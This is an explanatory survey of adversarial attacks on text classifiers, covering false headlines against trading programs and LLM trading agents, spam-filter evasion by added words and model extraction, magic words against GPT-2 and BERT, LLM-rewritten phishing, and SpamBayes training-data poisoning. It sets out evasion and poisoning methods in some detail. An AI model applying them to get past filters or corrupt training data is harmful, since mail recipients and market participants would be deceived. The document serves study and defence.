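Trading firms keep their programs secret, but Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026), in *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, built a realistic one for research. A language model first decides which company a headline is about. FinBERT, a model trained on financial text, then gives the headline a sentiment score from −1 (very bad news) to 1 (very good news). The program averages the day's scores for each company, and then averages the last seven days. A separate model predicts the next day's price from past prices and volumes. The program combines the two signals:

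combined score = *w*₁ × predicted price change + *w*₂ × seven-day sentiment

The weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ add up to 1. The program buys if the combined score is above a threshold, bets on a fall if it is below minus that threshold, and otherwise keeps its cash. The order goes through when the market next opens.

Suppose the weights are 0.9 and 0.1 and the threshold is 0.03. The price model predicts a 1% rise, daily sentiment averaged 0.3 over the previous six days, and today's three headlines score 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1. Today's average is 0.5, which makes the seven-day average about 0.33:

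0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.33 ≈ 0.042

The program buys. If an attacker adds one false headline that scores −0.9, today's average falls to 0.15, but the combined score is about 0.037 and the program still buys. If the attacker instead makes all three true headlines score −0.9, the combined score falls to about 0.022 and the program does not buy.

The seven-day average therefore gives this program some protection against a single false report. A program designed to profit from breaking news has to act immediately on one headline, so one false headline may be enough to mislead it.

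### A fake photograph, a tariff rumour and a tanker

On 22 May 2023, a fake photograph, possibly made with AI, appeared to show smoke from an explosion near the Pentagon. The S&P 500 fell about 0.3% just after 10 a.m. and quickly recovered, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fake AI Photo of Pentagon Blast Went Viral, Tripped Stocks* (2023). Dogwood reports that the Russian state broadcaster RT shared the claim, as did a Twitter account that falsely implied a link to Bloomberg News. Just before 10:30, the local fire department said there had been no explosion, according to Kertscher.

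Whoever made the image presumably meant to deceive people, but its original source is unknown, according to The New Arab. It is also unknown whether that person wanted to move the market. Many who shared the image may have believed it. Its effect on prices is uncertain too, since a fall of 0.3% can easily have other causes, and Snopes says only that the photograph "may have" caused the dip. An expert interviewed by DW thought most hedge funds' programs handled short-lived fakes better than people did, because the programs would not react to a brief price move. That is plausible for slow programs like the one in the example, but less so for programs that trade on breaking news.

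The false report of 7 April 2025 had a much larger effect. In a Fox News interview that morning, Kevin Hassett, an economic adviser to President Trump, was asked about a 90-day pause in new tariffs but did not announce one. About two hours later, an X account with some 800 followers posted that a pause was under consideration, the earliest such post Euronews (2025) found. According to GBH (2025), "Walter Bloomberg", an account with more than 850,000 followers and no connection to Bloomberg News, repeated the claim about a minute later.

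Share prices jumped after a false report of a Trump tariff pause. A CNBC anchor read the claim on air at around 10:15 and said the network would try to find its source, according to Wealth Professional's *Fake headline sends Wall Street into US$2.4 trillion whiplash*. An employee then wrongly thought that colleagues had confirmed it and put it in an on-screen banner by 10:18. Reuters distributed it at 10:20, citing CNBC. The White House denied the report, and prices fell back. Axios' *Markets lurch on false Trump tariff pause report* (2025) describes an 8% swing in about 30 minutes and attributes the claim to one person's misreading of Hassett's comment. Nobody has shown that anyone meant to deceive the market.

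Journalists' mistakes clearly helped to spread this report, but prices first rose before the television coverage. According to a news story linked by Axios, CNBC mentioned the claim while trying to explain why prices were moving, which probably made it look more credible. Many investors use software that scans text for reasons to buy or sell, according to the same story. Such software, or people who follow "Walter Bloomberg", may have started the rise.

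A false post in March 2026 coincided with an even larger price move. The United States was at war with Iran, and fighting had disrupted oil shipments through the Strait of Hormuz. On 10 March, US Energy Secretary Chris Wright's X account posted that the US Navy had escorted a tanker through the strait. US crude oil fell by as much as 19%, according to Fortune (2026). The post disappeared within minutes, and the White House said no escort had taken place. According to Al-Monitor (2026), the Energy Department told AFP that its staff had captioned a video incorrectly.

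The 19% fall overstates the effect of the post, because prices were already falling when it appeared (Bloomberg Government, *US Didn’t Escort Tanker Through Hormuz, Refuting Wright Post*, 2026). Crude still closed 11.9% down, at $83.45 (Business Today, 2026). If the 19% is measured from the previous day's price, oil had fallen by about $18 at its lowest point and recovered less than $7 by the close. Business Today also reports that an economist accused the government of manipulating the price. A mistake seems more likely, since the White House contradicted the post the same day.

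*The market moves before Trump posts* (Graham, Chorazy and Harrington, 2026) explains that programs can act on a post within seconds. But people were following all of these stories too, and the public evidence does not separate their trades from those made by programs. It does show that trusting only established sources is a limited defence. This would have kept a program from acting on the Pentagon rumour or the first tariff posts, but by 10:20 Reuters had published the tariff report. It would not have helped in 2013 or 2026, when the false posts came from genuine accounts.

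### Changing one word in a tweet

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Word is Worth A Thousand Dollars*, tested whether an attacker could make a model misread a true report. The three target models used tweets and past prices to predict whether a share would rise or fall the next day. Because an attacker cannot edit other people's tweets, the researchers copied a real tweet, changed one word, and added the copy to the model's input as a quote tweet, which is a repost with added text. One real tweet said the mining company BHP expected the details of a planned split "to be filled in on Tuesday". When the researchers added a copy with "exercised" in place of "filled", the model Stocknet predicted a fall instead of a rise.

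The attacker has to choose a tweet, a word in it and a synonym to replace it. These are yes-or-no choices, so the attacker has no gradient to follow. In this white-box attack, Xie and colleagues temporarily allowed fractions, such as 0.7 of one word and 0.3 of another, and used projected gradient descent to find the mixture that most increased the model's error. They then kept the options with the largest fractions.

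The experiment used tweets from 2014 to 2016 about 88 stocks. The attack reversed 16% to 17% of each model's correct predictions. Random changes reversed about 5% for two of the models but 12% for the third, so much of the effect on that model came simply from adding another tweet. Changing more words or more tweets helped only slightly.

Xie and colleagues also simulated an investor who started with $10,000, bought the shares that Stocknet predicted would rise, and sold them a day later. After about two years, the attack had cost this investor $3,200, or 32% of the starting sum.

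The success rates cover only predictions that were correct before the attack, and a real attacker could not know in advance which those were. Xie and colleagues say the best models of this kind are right about 60% of the time. If an attack reversed 16.5% of all predictions, right or wrong, then out of every 100 it would spoil about 10 of the 60 correct ones but also fix nearly 7 of the 40 wrong ones. Accuracy would fall only to about 57%.

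### Headlines that look the same to people

Rizvani and colleagues altered true headlines in ways that readers could not see. In one attack, they replaced letters in a company's name with Cyrillic letters that look identical, and FinBERT failed to match 99% of the headlines to the right company. In the other, they added the words "losses and layoffs" and hid them with web code, which reversed the sentiment of 66% of headlines.

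The researchers replayed 14 months of trading in ten large US stocks and altered the headlines about one stock on one day in each run. Without an attack, the program earned 19.2%. The Cyrillic letters lowered that return by an average of 3.7 percentage points and the hidden words by 3.2.

The worst case for both attacks was on 28 February 2024, when altered Tesla headlines reduced the return by 17.7 points. A day later, the Cyrillic attack on Nvidia headlines increased the return by 4.6 points. These are large effects for a single day, and they probably depend a lot on chance. One changed trade affects how much money is available for later ones, so a small early difference can grow in either direction.

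The attacker must also be able to alter a headline before the program receives it, for example as a dishonest editor. Rizvani and colleagues surveyed 27 finance professionals, 16 of whom said commercial data providers prepared their news. The researchers consider tampering inside such a provider unlikely. Programs that collect headlines from the web are more exposed. The researchers checked four common collection tools and found that three kept the hidden words and none converted the Cyrillic letters by default.

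### False news for AI trading agents

Some brokers now let customers hand their trading over to language models. Robinhood, for example, began a trial in 2026 that lets customers connect outside AI agents to their accounts. Wang and Saxena tested a simple agent of this type offline. It used GPT-4o-mini to read prices and news about a stock and decide whether to buy, sell or hold. They added one false item to the news and counted the attack as successful if the agent changed its action or the number of shares.

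Across 15 US stocks, false information succeeded in 62% of runs, compared with 14% for prompt injection. Two short false reports succeeded every time on every stock. One said a chief executive had been arrested, and the other said a finance chief had resigned after admitting to inflated revenue. The agent is supposed to act on bad news about a company, whereas an injected order to ignore its instructions conflicts with its task.

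When Wang and Saxena removed either the reference to federal investigators or urgent wording such as "BREAKING" from the arrest story, its success rate fell from 100% to 0%. They tested each version five times on a single stock, so the result may not hold generally.

More capable models resisted some attacks better than others. The table shows how often each type of false item changed a decision in a smaller test on five stocks.

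| Model | Invented event | Vague bad or good mood | Invented price indicators | Invented agreement between sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 53% | 20% | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 43% | 40% | 60% | 40% |

All three models are much weaker than current ones, but a label marked the false item as adversarial, which made the test easier. In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ignored every labelled item but changed its decision 46% of the time when the same items looked like ordinary headlines.

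Changing a trading program's decision does not necessarily cause a loss. In a replay of real prices for six stocks, a single false item changed the value of a $10,000 account by an average of only $30 to $125. The attacker can cause a trade but cannot control how the price then moves. It would be more dangerous if thousands of agents read the same post and traded in the same direction at once. Wang and Saxena did not test this, because they simulated only one account, whose orders had no effect on prices.

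An agent's design can limit the damage. Wang and Saxena reduced the attack's success rate from 75% to 9% by having three analyst models report to a fourth, which summarised their views for the trading model. When the analysts debated one another instead, the rate was 74%. *TradeTrap* (2025) fed false news to two kinds of agent. The more flexible agent's returns worsened, while the agent with a fixed procedure had stable returns, even though the false stories still influenced its decisions.

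Misreading is easier to fix than false news. Rizvani and colleagues wrote a filter that changes Cyrillic look-alikes back into Latin letters, and it stopped that attack every time, in under a tenth of a second per headline. An attacker could switch to other look-alike characters, but a programmer could add those to the filter. Such a filter can't catch a false report of an arrest, because a true report might use the same words. The program has to check the claim elsewhere, and if the story is true, faster traders may take the profit while it checks. In 2013, a program that waited ten minutes for confirmation would have avoided the whole crash.

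## Finding the words that pass a spam filter

A spammer writes the whole message, while an attacker who wants a trading program to misread a headline usually cannot edit the headline. The spammer's main difficulty is therefore finding out which words the filter associates with legitimate mail. Researchers had worked out how to search for those words by 2005, eight years before Szegedy and colleagues produced their altered photographs.

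### A spam score as a sum of words

In August 2002 the programmer Paul Graham, in *A Plan for Spam*, reported that a filter could stop nearly all spam by combining the spam probabilities of individual words. The standard version of this idea, naive Bayes, learns how often each word appears in spam and in ham, and scores a message by adding up natural logarithms:

score = log(*P*(spam) / *P*(ham)) + Σ log(*P*(word | spam) / *P*(word | ham))

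The first term depends on how much incoming mail is spam, and the sum covers the words in the message. A word that appears in 4% of spam and 0.2% of ham adds log 20, or about 3, to the score. A word that appears in 3% of spam and 5% of ham adds log 0.6, or about −0.5. The filter blocks the message if the score reaches a threshold.

Suppose a message scores 4 and the threshold is 0. The spammer adds innocent words that each subtract 0.5. Eight of them bring the score to 0, which the filter still blocks, and a ninth brings it to −0.5, which passes. The advertisement is unchanged, but the filter's odds have moved from about 55 to 1 in favour of spam to about 5 to 3 against.

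Nine ordinary words count for more than they should because the method is "naive", meaning that it treats each word as independent evidence. In real mail, "meeting", "agenda" and "minutes" tend to appear together, so the second and third add little information, but the filter counts all three in full. It also ignores whether the words have anything to do with the rest of the message.

In *So Far, So Good*, Graham (2003) saw only two ways past such a filter: adding more innocent words or using fewer suspicious ones. Spammers were already trying both, and his filter still caught over 99.7% of spam. But in January 2004 a mailing-list user described spam that had passed a Bayesian filter by combining two lines of advertising with twenty lines of random words (vogt, 2004, *spam with anti-bayesian parts*). The filter had put the probability of spam at 70%, evidently too low to block the messages.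 This attack was used in the wild, though we can't tell from one person's report how often it worked.

### Guessing words and testing them

Paul Graham doubted that spammers could find the right words, because the most innocent words in a person's mail, such as friends' names and terms from work, differ for every recipient.

*Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) describes two attacks on the open-source filter POPFile, presented at a conference in 2004. The first added random words to a short spam message, without any feedback on which messages got through, and only 0.04% did. The second also included a web bug, a remote image that lets the sender detect when somebody has opened the message. Whenever a message got through, Graham-Cumming used its random words to train a second filter, which learned which words helped. After 10,000 messages to a single user, this produced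 a small set of words that could get a spam message past POPFile.

Graham-Cumming calls these attacks poisoning, but they are evasion, because they do not change the filter. The second attack was impractical against a single victim, and an email program that does not load remote images defeats it completely. But it showed that feedback matters far more than the number of extra words.

An attacker could also learn one person's vocabulary without sending test messages, though this worked less well than the web bug. Graham-Cumming (2004), in *spam classification breaker*, looked at uncommon words that appeared online near the researcher's own email address and found that about 40% were "pure ham" to the filter. Programs that collect addresses for spammers already visit those pages, so they could collect the words too. This weakens Paul Graham's argument, at least for people who write a lot in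 public.

Other early results conflicted. According to Graham-Cumming, Wittel and Wu found in 2004 that adding 100 random words, or 50 common English ones, got spam past SpamBayes, but neither attack worked against another filter, CRM-114. Critics objected that the test messages had very little header information, which real filters rely on heavily.

### Nine words or a hundred

The most careful early measurements come from Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*. They trained two filters, one naive Bayes and one maximum entropy, on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had volunteered to label. Both filters add up word weights and compare the total with a threshold. Naive Bayes calculates each weight from the word's own frequency, while maximum entropy training chooses the weights that best separate the labelled messages.

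Lowd and Meek then counted how many words a spammer would have to add to get half of the blocked spam through. Adding random dictionary words made the spam more likely to be blocked, because so many spammers had already used them that an average dictionary word had become a sign of spam. Common English words helped, but the spammer usually needed about a thousand or more.

A better method was to choose words that were common in ordinary English and rare in spam. Collections of both were public, so the spammer could choose the words without sending any email. When the ordinary English came from Reuters news articles, it took 112 words to pass the naive Bayes filter and 735 to pass the maximum entropy filter. When it came from posts on the discussion network Usenet, it took 257 words for naive Bayes and 149 for maximum entropy. A spammer who did not know which kind of filter a provider used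 could therefore easily pick the wrong source.

The spammer can remove that uncertainty by sending test messages. They start with one message that passes and one that does not, and turn the first into the second a word at a time until the filter blocks it. The resulting message is only just spam. The spammer then adds each word in a dictionary to this message separately, and any word that gets it through is a good one. A longer version also ranks the good words by checking which can outweigh a known bad word.

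| How the spammer chose the words | Words needed, naive Bayes | Test messages | Words needed, maximum entropy | Test messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the best public texts | 112 | 0 | 149 | 0 |
| First good words found | 59 | 3,083 | 20 | 4,262 |
| Best good words | 29 | 61,982 | 9 | 68,987 |

Whether 60,000 test messages are worth sending depends on the size of the target. Lowd and Meek considered 100,000 test messages reasonable for a spammer who wanted to deliver 10 million messages, but thought 10,000 might be too many if the filter protected only 1,000 accounts.

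The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than the naive Bayes filter on ordinary mail, but it was easier to fool once the spammer could test words, because it relied heavily on a few of them. Its most innocent word provided 63% of the weight needed to get a typical blocked message through, compared with 13% in the naive Bayes filter. The nine words in the worked example provided 12.5% each, so they were about as good as any a spammer could have found for the naive Bayes filter.

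Lowd and Meek ran these experiments offline, on real mail, with filters they had trained themselves. They set both filters to block 10% of legitimate messages, a rate no provider could accept, though some of those "errors" were messages that users had mislabelled. This setting did not exaggerate the danger, since the filters were easier to fool in a brief test at 5%. This was presumably because a filter that blocks less legitimate mail also lets through spam that is closer to the boundary.

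### Retraining on the disguised spam

Frequent retraining was the only defence that Lowd and Meek found effective. They let a spammer add up to 100 words to each message from a list of 1,000. With the ranked list, 87% of the spam that the naive Bayes filter had blocked got through, as did 99.9% of the spam that the maximum entropy filter had blocked. They then retrained both filters on another 5,000 messages, with the spam disguised in the same way. After retraining, both filters blocked about as much disguised spam as they had originally blocked ordinary spam.

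This is encouraging, but the test favoured the defence. The spammer kept using the old word list after the filters had changed, and the researchers used test data to choose how heavily to weight the new messages. They also needed correct labels for the disguised spam, and an attacker who controls some of the labelling accounts could falsify those labels. Lowd and Meek say they assume, and hope, that a provider can retrain faster than spammers can find new words.

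### The cheapest message that gets through

A spammer wants to change the advertisement as little as possible, because each added or disguised word makes it less convincing. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, generalized this to the problem of finding the message that passes the filter with the fewest changes from the ideal advertisement, using only the filter's yes-or-no output.

For a filter that adds up word weights, they proved that an attacker can always get within a factor of two of the minimum, with a number of queries that does not grow explosively with the size of the vocabulary. The attacker starts from a legitimate message, which differs from the advertisement in many words, and keeps trying two moves:

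- undo one of the differences;
- replace two of the differences with a single new one.

If the message still passes, the attacker keeps the new version. The search ends when neither move works. The final message then has at most twice as many changes as it needs. If fewer than half as many were enough, at least one of those changes would do more to get the message past the filter than some two of the current changes combined, so the second move would still work.

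An attacker can find a nearly optimal disguise this way without learning the whole filter. Copying the filter exactly is harder. Lowd and Meek proved that even finding out whether a particular word can ever affect the answer is NP-complete, which means no known method is fast in every case.

They tested a faster version of the procedure on the same kinds of filter, with 1,000 runs for each combination of filter and word list. With a dictionary of 23,000 words, a typical run changed 23 words to pass the naive Bayes filter and 10 to pass the maximum entropy filter. No run changed more than 1.5 times the minimum number of words. A typical run took 261,000 queries for naive Bayes and 119,000 for maximum entropy. Limiting the dictionary to the 1,000 most common words cut this to 25,000 and 10,000, but required a few more changes.

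These figures exclude the 16% of naive Bayes runs and 28% of maximum entropy runs in which the attacker could not find the boundary because features outside the message body determined how the filter classified the message. The filters also stayed the same during the tests, but a real provider might change its filter while a spammer spent a week sending it 261,000 test messages.

The image attacks of 2013 and later use much of the same reasoning. Goodfellow and colleagues also explained their results as the sum of many small effects that all push a score in one direction. The spam researchers had fewer numbers to change and no gradient, but they had already measured the smallest successful change and attacked models using only queries.

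### Copying Proofpoint's scores

In 2019 Will Pearce and Nick Landers, researchers at Silent Break Security, tried the approach on Proofpoint's commercial email filter. *Proofpoint Functional Extraction* (Pearce and Landers, 2019) describes code that collects scored emails from the filter and trains a copy of its model on them. They presented the work on 7 September 2019, according to the listing for DerbyCon's *42* (2019).

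Proofpoint's filter wrote its scores into each email's headers, the technical lines that most people never see. A spammer cannot normally read the headers of other people's mail. But if the spammer writes to a nonexistent address at a Proofpoint customer, the customer's mail server may return the message with the scores in its headers.

As with image classifiers, a score is much more useful to an attacker than a yes or no. If adding a word moves a message from 300 to 320 on a scale of 1 to 999, the attacker learns that the word helps, even though the filter may still block the message. This attacker can therefore learn something from every email, while Lowd and Meek's attacker had to stay right at the boundary to learn anything.

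PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion*, a copy of the case record in MITRE's ATLAS catalogue, describes the steps. The email headers contained several scores, and the researchers chose one called "mlxlogscore" because it correlated with the others. Higher values meant a safer message. They trained a small neural network to predict this score from the words in an email, ignoring their order, and then searched the network for words that strongly affected its predictions. "Calculation", "asset" and "tyson" raised the score, while "software", "99" and "unsub" lowered it. The researchers used what they learned to write malicious emails that got better scores from the real system.

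This is model extraction used for evasion. Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) also reports this pattern from the company's own experience.

It is less clear how far the evasion succeeded. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, says the researchers bypassed the live system and their emails went undetected. But its entry is based on the ATLAS case study, so it does not independently confirm the result, and neither record includes a delivery rate. The official vulnerability entry, CVE-2019-20634, which OpenCVE (2020) reproduces, makes a weaker claim. It says an attacker can write emails that receive better scores "with a goal of delivering malicious emails", but a better score does not guarantee delivery.

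### Proofpoint's reply

Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) accepts that all versions of its email protection product were affected but disputes how much this mattered. The copied score was an interim one that the product did not use directly to block spam. The engine that produced it, MLX, looked only for spam, not viruses or malware. Proofpoint also updated its spam rules every five minutes, so an attacker's knowledge would soon be out of date.

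Proofpoint's main argument was that the vast majority of its customers also used a second, newer engine, which updated its scoring in real time and separately for each recipient. Words that helped with one recipient might then not help with another, and a large batch of collected scores would not describe any single person's filter.

Proofpoint rated the weakness 3.7 out of 10, or low, and Intruder, a vulnerability-tracking service, lists the same score. Proofpoint advised customers to reject mail to nonexistent addresses before it reached a server that might return it. It said they could also remove the score header without making the filter less effective.

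Proofpoint's statement that the interim score was "not used directly" leaves open that it contributed to the final decision, and the researchers had chosen that score because it moved with the others. New rules every five minutes would stop a particular spam campaign quickly, but they might not change the weight of a word like "asset", and Proofpoint did not say how often the model itself changed. The codes behind Proofpoint's own severity rating also indicate that the weakness is confirmed and that working attack code is available.

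The second engine is a much better defence because innocent words differ from person to person, as Paul Graham pointed out in 2002. Pearce and Landers copied only MLX, so their result does not show that a spammer could regularly reach the inboxes of customers with both engines. However, Proofpoint published no test in which the second engine caught the disguised emails. The case is strong evidence that outsiders could copy a deployed model from scores its owner did not need to expose, but weaker evidence about how much spam this would have delivered.

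### Magic words against language models

Newer filters can use language models, which take account of word order and context, so a list of unrelated innocent words should be less effective against them. In *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection*, Tang and Li (2025) tested this on GPT-2 and BERT, two small, older models that they trained to recognise spam.

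The researchers found their "magic words" using a simpler filter and relied on them also working against the target filter. They used projected gradient descent, the standard image attack, to adjust the word frequencies of spam messages until the simpler filter accepted them. They then kept the words whose frequencies had changed most and that appeared only in legitimate emails. This gave 11 words for a collection of about 33,000 emails from the energy company Enron and 23 for LingSpam, a set of 2,827 emails mostly from a mailing list for linguists. The table shows how much spam the filters then missed, depending on where the words appeared.

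| Position of the magic words | GPT-2, Enron | BERT, Enron | GPT-2, LingSpam | BERT, LingSpam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No magic words | 0.9% | 1.2% | 3.3% | 1.9% |
| Start of the message | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| After the first sentence | 32.8% | 34.5% | 42.9% | 44.9% |
| After the third sentence | 10.2% | 13.1% | 20.4% | 12.2% |
| End of the message | 5.4% | 2.8% | 10.2% | 4.1% |

Tang and Li think the opening words dominate because language models use them to interpret what follows. A simpler explanation is that their filters process only the first 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each message. Rare names such as "enrononline" split into several tokens, so the magic words probably filled most or all of that space and left little room for the advertisement. The limit would also explain why the words had so little effect at the end of a message, which the filter usually never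 reached. The 100% figures therefore reflect a length limit in the preprocessing more than how language models work. An operator could fix that by having the filter process the whole message.

The results for words placed after the first sentence are more informative, though the length limit affects them too. Turning the words into grammatical sentences there raised the share of missed Enron spam to 49.8% for GPT-2, but only 37.7% for BERT. Further down the message, sentences sometimes worked less well than the bare list of words.

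The magic words also depend on the mail used to train the filter. "Kaminski" is a sign of legitimate mail to a filter trained on Enron's email, as "phonetic" is to one trained on linguists' email, but neither word would help a spammer much at another organisation. Even without an attacker, a GPT-2 filter trained on Enron was only 76.2% accurate on LingSpam, compared with 98.8% on Enron. Tang and Li call this a data poisoning attack, but nobody had falsified any data, and the filter did worse because it had learned what one company's mail looked like.

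### Letting a language model rewrite the spam

Adding magic words leaves the advertisement intact but surrounds it with text that may puzzle the reader. A spammer can also rewrite the advertisement to remove the suspicious words, which is the second of the two methods Paul Graham described. Suppose the message that scored 4 contains suspicious words worth 6 and innocent words worth −2. If a language model replaces all the suspicious words with neutral ones, the score falls to −2 without any added magic words.

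In *SoK*, Chen, Wu and colleagues reviewed 56 studies, dated 2021 to 2026, of phishing text written by language models. Phishing messages try to trick people into revealing passwords or taking some other harmful step. Several studies used what the review calls stealth rewriting, in which the model rephrases an existing message to make it harder to detect while keeping its purpose. Some asked the model for a single new version, and others for several rounds of changes. One automated the search by developing several promising versions in parallel. Like Lowd and Meek's spammer, such a program can try alternatives and keep what works, but it can change whole sentences in each attempt.

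The measured effects vary widely. *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (Kulal, Arannonu et al., 2025) cites an experiment in which a spam detector's accuracy fell from 96% to 78% on spam written by ChatGPT. If that test contained only spam, the detector went from missing 4 messages in 100 to missing 22. The paper also cites a study in which phishing emails written by ChatGPT, Claude and Bard evaded detection in over 70% of tests. The two studies tested different detectors on different kinds of message, so neither result is a general rate. Both also used text that a model wrote from scratch, and rewritten versions of existing emails may evade detection at different rates.

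Kulal and colleagues built a detector that corrects spelling and separates run-together words before classifying a message. This should help against deliberate misspellings, but not against a fluent rewrite, which has no such errors to correct. On emails set aside to imitate real use, the detector was 94.3% accurate. Calling every message legitimate would have been 83.3% accurate, because only 4,491 of the 26,949 emails were phishing. All the legitimate emails came from Enron in 2001 and 2002, and the phishing emails dated from 2015 to 2024. A detector could therefore do well partly by telling old office mail from newer mail, and today's legitimate mail would be harder to separate from phishing.

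Criminals appear to use language models for this work. Chen and colleagues cite industry reports that 82.6% of analysed phishing emails showed signs of AI use, and that people clicked on up to 54% of AI-assisted messages, compared with about 12% of traditional ones. Neither figure measures evasion, because the first doesn't show how many emails got past a filter and the second covers only what people did after seeing them. The click rate suggests that a rewritten message can still be persuasive, while one that opens with a list of Enron employees probably would not be.

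A provider can also check things that rewriting the text does not change, such as the sender. Proofpoint points out that a language model can imitate a company's emails but cannot send them from the company's systems, so sender checks still work against forged addresses. They are less useful when the spammer has taken over a genuine account.

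## Corrupting a spam filter's training data

Lowd and Meek's best defence against added words was to retrain the filter often. But spammers send some of the mail used for retraining, so an attacker can use it to poison the filter.

An attacker can corrupt the training data by falsifying labels or by choosing what correctly labeled spam contains. A filter that trains on a spam message treats every word in it as stronger evidence of spam. A spammer who fills messages with "agenda" and "invoice" therefore makes other people's office mail look more like spam, even though the provider labels the spammer's messages correctly.

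### How SpamBayes scores a message

Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, tested this kind of attack in 2008 on SpamBayes, the open-source filter that sorts mail into spam, ham and unsure. SpamBayes first gives each word *w* a raw score:

*P*(*w*) = *N*ₕ*N*ₛ(*w*) / (*N*ₕ*N*ₛ(*w*) + *N*ₛ*N*ₕ(*w*))

Here *N*ₛ and *N*ₕ are the numbers of spam and ham messages in the training set, and *N*ₛ(*w*) and *N*ₕ(*w*) are the numbers that contain the word. Because a word seen only once or twice gives an unreliable score, SpamBayes mixes the raw score with a standard guess *x*:

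*f*(*w*) = (*s*·*x* + *N*(*w*)·*P*(*w*)) / (*s* + *N*(*w*))

*N*(*w*) counts all training messages with the word, and *s* sets how much weight the guess gets.

To judge a new message, SpamBayes takes up to 150 words whose scores lie furthest from 0.5, and ignores any between 0.4 and 0.6. It combines these *n* words as follows:

message score = (1 + *H* − *S*) / 2

*H* = 1 − χ²₂ₙ(−2 Σ log *f*(*w*))

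χ²₂ₙ is the cumulative chi-square distribution with 2*n* degrees of freedom. In plainer terms, *H* is the chance that *n* random numbers between 0 and 1 would have a product no larger than the product of the word scores. Spammy words have scores near 1, so their product is large and *H* is close to 1. *S* is the same calculation with 1 − *f*(*w*) in place of *f*(*w*). By default, a message score up to 0.15 means ham and a score above 0.9 means spam.

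Suppose the training set has 5,000 spam and 5,000 ham messages, and a word appears in 2 of the spam and 20 of the ham. Its raw score is about 0.09. An attacker now sends 101 spam messages containing the word, and the filter learns from them:

5,000 × 103 / (5,000 × 103 + 5,101 × 20) ≈ 0.83

If a legitimate message has two such words and no others that count, its score rises from 0.03 to 0.91 (ignoring the small correction for rare words), and SpamBayes treats it as spam. A more common word, found in 50 spam and 500 ham messages, also starts with a score of 0.09 but rises only to 0.23. The attack therefore most affects less common words, such as the names of colleagues and projects, which often mark a message as legitimate.

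### Filling spam with ordinary words

Adding a word to the attack messages raises that word's score and barely affects other words' scores. A higher word score never lowers a message's score, so an attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail does best by including every possible word. Nelson and colleagues call the practical version of this a dictionary attack.

Nelson and colleagues tried two word lists, a dictionary of 98,568 English words and the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet posts. The Usenet list did more damage because it included slang and common misspellings. The filter trained on 10,000 messages, half of them spam, from a public collection built around Enron's email. Nelson and colleagues restricted the attacker by leaving the attack messages' headers empty and always training the filter on those messages as spam.

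The Usenet version of the attack made SpamBayes misclassify 36% of legitimate mail with 101 attack messages, or 1% of the training set. Nelson and colleagues judged that most users would then gain nothing from the filter. They counted "unsure" as nearly as bad as "spam" for a legitimate message, since somebody has to look for the message in either case. A spammer gains if the victim turns the filter off.

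The 1% figure is a little misleading, as the paper acknowledges, because the attack messages are very long. When the attack made up 2% of the messages, the Usenet version contained about 6.4 times as many words as the whole original training set, so at 1% it must have contained roughly three times as many. An operator who looked at message size would notice this at once. In *interesting paper*, a post to the SpamBayes mailing list, Mason (2008) suggested limiting how many words the filter learns from one message. That would force the attacker to send many more messages, each with a smaller part of the dictionary.

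### Blocking one expected message

An attacker who knows roughly what a particular message will contain needs far fewer words. Nelson and colleagues describe a contractor who wants to keep a customer from receiving competing bids. The contractor sends the customer spam that mentions the competitors, their products and their employees. Once the filter has trained on this spam, it sends the real bids to the spam folder, and the customer may conclude that nobody else was interested.

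To test this focused attack, the researchers picked 20 legitimate emails at random as targets and started from a mailbox of 5,000 messages, half of them spam. They varied how many of the target's words the attacker could guess. With 300 attack messages and only 30% of the words, the attack changed the filter's classification of 60% of the targets. With 100 attack messages and half the words, it succeeded 32% of the time. Twenty targets is a small sample, but guessing a minority of the words was enough in many cases, because the guessed words' scores rose much more than the other words' scores fell.

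The attack suits any message that follows a template. *Reverse Bayesian Poisoning* (2017) applied it to online elections, where the voting system emails each voter an invitation. The attacker sends the voter spam built from the invitation's wording, and the voter's filter, trained on that spam, then hides the real invitation. This is harder to notice than an attack that crashes the voting server, because a voter who never sees the invitation may not realize it is missing.

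Both of the 2008 attacks block legitimate mail. A follow-up paper, *Misleading learners* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2009), added an attack that gets spam into the inbox. In all of this work, the researchers attacked their own copies of SpamBayes offline, and nobody checked whether a real organisation would have trained on the attack messages.

### What the two defences cost

The first defence Nelson and colleagues tried was Reject On Negative Impact (RONI). Before the filter learns from a message, RONI measures how much harm the message would do. It draws 20 training messages and 50 test messages at random, trains one small filter with the new message and another without it, and compares their errors. It repeats this five times and rejects the message if the average harm is too large.

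In a small test, RONI caught every dictionary attack message and rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. Training on an attack message reduced the number of legitimate messages the filter classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, compared with at most 4.4 for ordinary spam. The effect was easy to detect because the filter had only 20 other training messages, so a single bad one made a large difference. RONI requires several extra training runs for every message the filter might learn from, which is a heavy computing load for a provider that handles millions. It also failed completely against the focused attack, because the message the attack was meant to block had not arrived yet and so could not be among the test messages.

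The other defence adjusts the two thresholds instead of the data. The dictionary attack raises the scores of both spam and ham, so spam may still score higher than ham. The filter trains on half of its messages, scores the other half, and sets new thresholds where they best separate the two kinds. This kept ham out of the spam folder at every strength of attack, though a moderate amount became "unsure". But nearly all spam became "unsure" too, even when attack messages made up only 1% of the training set, so the user would again have to sort spam by hand.

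### Who said poisoning worked

Companies had been arguing about poisoning for years before these experiments. Graham-Cumming noticed in 2006 that each side's opinion matched its products. Postini and Cloudmark, which sold non-Bayesian filters, said that poisoning worked. Process Software, which sold a Bayesian filter, said it had little effect, and Paul Graham, whose filter was also Bayesian, doubted that it worked. Graham-Cumming was not neutral either, since he developed POPFile, a Bayesian filter, though it was free.

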